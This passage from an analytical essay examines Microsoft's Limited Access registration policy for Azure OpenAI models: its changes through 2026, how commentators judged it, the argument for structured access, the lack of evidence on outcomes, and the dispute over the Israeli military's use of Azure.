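Under the policy in force in June 2026, Microsoft required registration only from customers who wanted to use a model it had designated as Limited Access or who sought approval to change the safety filters or abuse monitoring. The policy covered all the models that Microsoft itself sold through Azure, including some from developers other than OpenAI.

Microsoft also relaxed its rules on use. By June 2026, it no longer limited customers to the uses they had registered, and permitted any use that complied with its product terms and code of conduct. A company that started by summarizing documents could later add a writing assistant without telling Microsoft, as long as it used unrestricted models. Microsoft now had to detect prohibited uses without a registered purpose to compare them with.

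Microsoft kept its tightest controls on changes to the safeguards. Customers could adjust the filters, which Microsoft now called guardrails, without permission, but they needed approval to turn them partly or fully off or to change the abuse monitoring. As in 2024, Microsoft accepted these requests from customers and partners with an account team, and it now also accepted them from those in eligible programmes. Microsoft warned that the criteria for turning off monitoring might be even stricter for some advanced models.

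The older system also lasted longer in Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors. *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, a Microsoft form that was online in September 2025, still required customers to register every use and permitted only the uses Microsoft had listed. A year earlier, Microsoft had stopped requiring most commercial customers to register.

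## How the policy was judged

Few people outside Microsoft seem to have assessed its access rules in print. Journalists mostly reported what the company required, and customers complained about the procedure. Researchers wrote about controlled access to AI models in general, usually citing OpenAI's own API as the example.

### Early reactions

In 2021, *GPT-3 for All*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, came closest to a verdict. It warned that GPT-3 tended to produce biased, objectionable and confused text, and said that whether Microsoft's version solved this "remains to be seen". It also doubted that Microsoft and OpenAI would be the only suppliers for long. AI21 Labs already offered free access to a trial version of Jurassic-1, a model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3.

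When Microsoft opened applications in May 2022, TechTarget contrasted the company's vetting with Meta's recent release of a similarly sized model that users could run on their own servers. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, the outside expert in the article, did not comment on the vetting but called the moment important because it showed how closely Microsoft and OpenAI now worked together.

Reporters were similarly neutral when the service became generally available in January 2023. CIO Dive described the application requirement as one way providers were trying to reassure businesses. Redmond Channel Partner mentioned Tay, a chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce hateful messages. Neither publication predicted whether the review would prevent a similar incident.

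Customers were more critical, though they objected more to the forms than to the principle of limiting access. They reported problems such as the closed registration form in Shitrit's thread. In *I cant use my corporate account for azure openai*, Costea, writing from Nokia, asked for help and was told that a "gating team" would review an application within ten business days. People go to support forums when something has failed, so these threads show that applicants had problems but not how often.

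### The argument for reviewing uses

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the general case for this kind of policy, using OpenAI's API as its main example. It does not discuss Azure. Structured access means offering a model through a controlled interface, with limits built into the software or the admission procedure. For instance, a developer can vet users and turn away those who want to use a language model to diagnose patients, without removing medical material from its training data.

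Shevlane argues that holding back part of a model's code is a poor substitute for controlling access to the model, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft researchers released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate text unless they found the missing code online, and those who did could use the model without restriction.

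For Azure OpenAI Service, the argument depends on the claims that harm depends on how people use a model, that a customer's application for access reveals the intended use, that Microsoft can detect when the customer uses the model differently, and that the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks of delaying or excluding applicants.

The harm a model can do depends on how it is used. The French company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot, and The Batch reported that it told a fake patient who wanted to die, "I think you should." The same model was useful to CarMax, which used it for text about used cars and had editors check the results. Some faults may occur in every use, such as the association between Islam and violence that researchers found in GPT-3. Filters and human checks can deal with some of those, and the review only has to catch the dangers that vary with the setting.

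A harder problem is that Microsoft's 2024 form described uses largely as tasks. A phone company summarising its customers' calls and an intelligence agency summarising intercepted calls are doing the same task, but people on the intercepted calls may face arrest or worse. Microsoft also asked for the applicant's industry, which would help reviewers tell the two apart if they checked it.

An application may not reveal how the service will be used, because applicants can lie or may not yet know what their product will become. But Microsoft also required applicants to identify themselves and their Azure subscription. An established company has more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous user does, so the form could deter some misuse even if nobody read it closely.

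The application therefore checks who the customer is as much as what it plans to do. In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft pledged to support an expanded version of "know-your-customer", the banking practice of verifying clients' identities (Microsoft, 2023). However, identity checks do little to stop a well-known organisation with a harmful purpose.

Shevlane gives an example of how a provider can detect a developer departing from the use it promised. The developer promises a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions, and puts each user's question into a fixed template that shows the model declining to discuss politics. Because the provider receives the whole prompt, it could notice if the developer dropped the template and let the bot talk about anything.

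In an October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it monitored for recurring content or behaviour that suggested a breach of the code of conduct or other terms. The code forbade customers to exceed their registered uses, but Microsoft did not describe routinely comparing a customer's traffic with the uses on its form. Approved customers could also turn the monitoring off.

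Even patchy monitoring gives a provider some control. This is a good argument for hosting a model and keeping logs, as OpenAI also did, but a weaker one for asking applicants about their purposes in advance. The form could give reviewers a stated purpose to compare with suspicious traffic, but that helps only if they make the comparison.

**The policy prevents more harm than it causes.** Refusing an applicant prevents harm only if the applicant can't do the same thing elsewhere. Applicants Microsoft refused could usually still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's more open API. This reduces the benefit of Microsoft's review, but it also reduces the harm done by exclusion, since a harmless start-up that Microsoft turned away could go to OpenAI.

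The policy mainly burdened customers who needed Azure in particular, for example because their data had to stay within its security controls. Many got an answer in a day or two, a small delay for a business project, so the burden was probably light for the typical approved company. A closed application form or a refusal for lack of an account team could be a much greater burden. Nobody has measured the policy's benefit, so it is hard to say whether it outweighed the burden.

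Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power with AI developers, who may have a commercial interest in their own decisions. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He adds that publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say over how others use it.

Microsoft's policy gave rejected customers no one to appeal to, since the company granted access at its sole discretion. In 2023 Microsoft supported government licensing of highly capable models, but its proposal concerned how companies develop and deploy such models and would not by itself have given rejected customers a way to appeal.

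### Scarce capacity and established customers

Microsoft had reasons besides safety for limiting access. Packt's *Azure OpenAI*, a technical book, cites high demand, upcoming product improvements and Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI. The book is a secondary source, but its account is consistent with what Microsoft said elsewhere. In 2023, a Microsoft employee attributed the managed-customer rule to demand, and a product page listed capacity as a criterion for approval.

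Scarce computing capacity could explain why GPT-4 had a waiting list and why the service opened slowly. It does not explain well why Microsoft set conditions on particular uses, such as requiring sign-in for writing assistants but not for search tools. A popular search tool could use more computing power than a small writing assistant, so a company concerned only with capacity would have set different conditions.

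The preference for established customers is harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) called the company's relationships with managed customers "trusted partnerships", and familiarity with a customer is a legitimate safety consideration. But Microsoft presumably assigns account teams to customers who spend more, so the preference also rewarded its best clients, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration counted.

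Mixed motives do not show that the review failed. Microsoft could have limited access partly for commercial reasons and still turned away applicants likely to misuse the service. To find out whether it did, one would have to look at which applicants it approved and how they used the service. Shevlane likewise says that OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for its API controls, and does not treat the commercial reasons as grounds for dismissing the safety ones.

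Motives matter more for how long a policy will last. A company that reviews customers partly because it is short of computing capacity has less reason to continue once the shortage ends, even if the risk of misuse is unchanged.

### Evidence of results

Microsoft does not appear to have published how many applications it received or refused under Limited Access, or how many customers lost access for going beyond their registered uses. Its 2024 transparency report explained the registration rules and the special treatment of managed customers, but this does not show what the policy achieved.

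Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures do not cover applications for Azure's models, because they count internal reviews of technology that Microsoft was preparing to release. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases were custom solutions that Microsoft developed for customers.

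According to the same report, Microsoft's security response centre, which investigates problems that researchers and others report, received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025. Over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. These figures do not measure how often Microsoft acted against an Azure customer.

No outside audit of Limited Access seems to have appeared either. Microsoft has allowed a test of this kind on another product, its image generator Designer. It worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sources, to see whether Designer would illustrate false political stories. Of 275 images, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its safeguards, repeated the prompts that had produced such content and reported that the share had fallen to 3.6%. An auditor could similarly have tested Limited Access by submitting applications for prohibited uses and counting the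 approvals.

There is a little evidence on human review, one of the safeguards Microsoft encouraged. CarMax's summaries had an "80 percent editorial approval rate", according to Redmond Channel Partner. If that means editors rejected one draft in five, they kept many unsatisfactory texts off the website. But CarMax had its own reasons to check what it published and might have done so without Microsoft's rules.

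### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The best-documented dispute over a customer's use of Microsoft's AI concerns the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press published *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) based on internal company data and interviews. They found that the military bought OpenAI models through Azure, and that in March 2024 its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology reached nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

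An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls. Staff could then check this material against the military's own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation. The military replied that analysts independently examine targets together with senior officers, and that AI makes intelligence more accurate.

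The data did not show which OpenAI models the military used. The investigation therefore supports the claims that the military bought OpenAI models and used Azure for intelligence work, but it does not establish that an OpenAI model chose a target.

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm. Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or AI code of conduct. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

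That conclusion stood for about four months. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

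None of these accounts mentions Limited Access. For most of the period the Associated Press examined, Microsoft's general rules required customers to register for OpenAI models, so the ministry may have completed a form. No public evidence shows whether it did, what uses it listed or whether Microsoft was monitoring its prompts. When Microsoft disabled the services, it cited its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance by any customer.

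In the weeks after the October attack, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages. It reviewed these requests individually, approving some and denying others. Microsoft described this help as special access beyond its commercial agreements, so it doesn't show how the ordinary application process worked.

The case is still relevant to whether a cloud provider can detect misuse. Smith said Microsoft had examined financial statements, internal documents and messages but never the ministry's own content, because it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) objected that this did not answer what data the military had stored or how it had used that data.

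Abuse monitoring might have caught some prompts to OpenAI models, but it would not reveal an archive of recordings stored elsewhere on Azure. Reading everything customers store would reveal far more, but it would destroy the confidentiality that hospitals and banks pay for. Microsoft's choice not to do so is defensible, though it leaves the company relying on its own records and on people who come forward to find misuse.

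The case also raises doubts about relying on account teams for enforcement, which works only if staff report the problems they know about. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

Microsoft could withdraw the services, as Shevlane's argument for hosting predicts, but it could not stop the ministry from continuing elsewhere. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

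Covington's findings did not change after September. In the final summary, released in 2026, Microsoft said it was strengthening its review of national security work before it signs contracts, and would reconsider how its policies apply when a project or its circumstances change. It had also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. By then, Microsoft no longer required ordinary Azure customers to keep to the uses they had registered.
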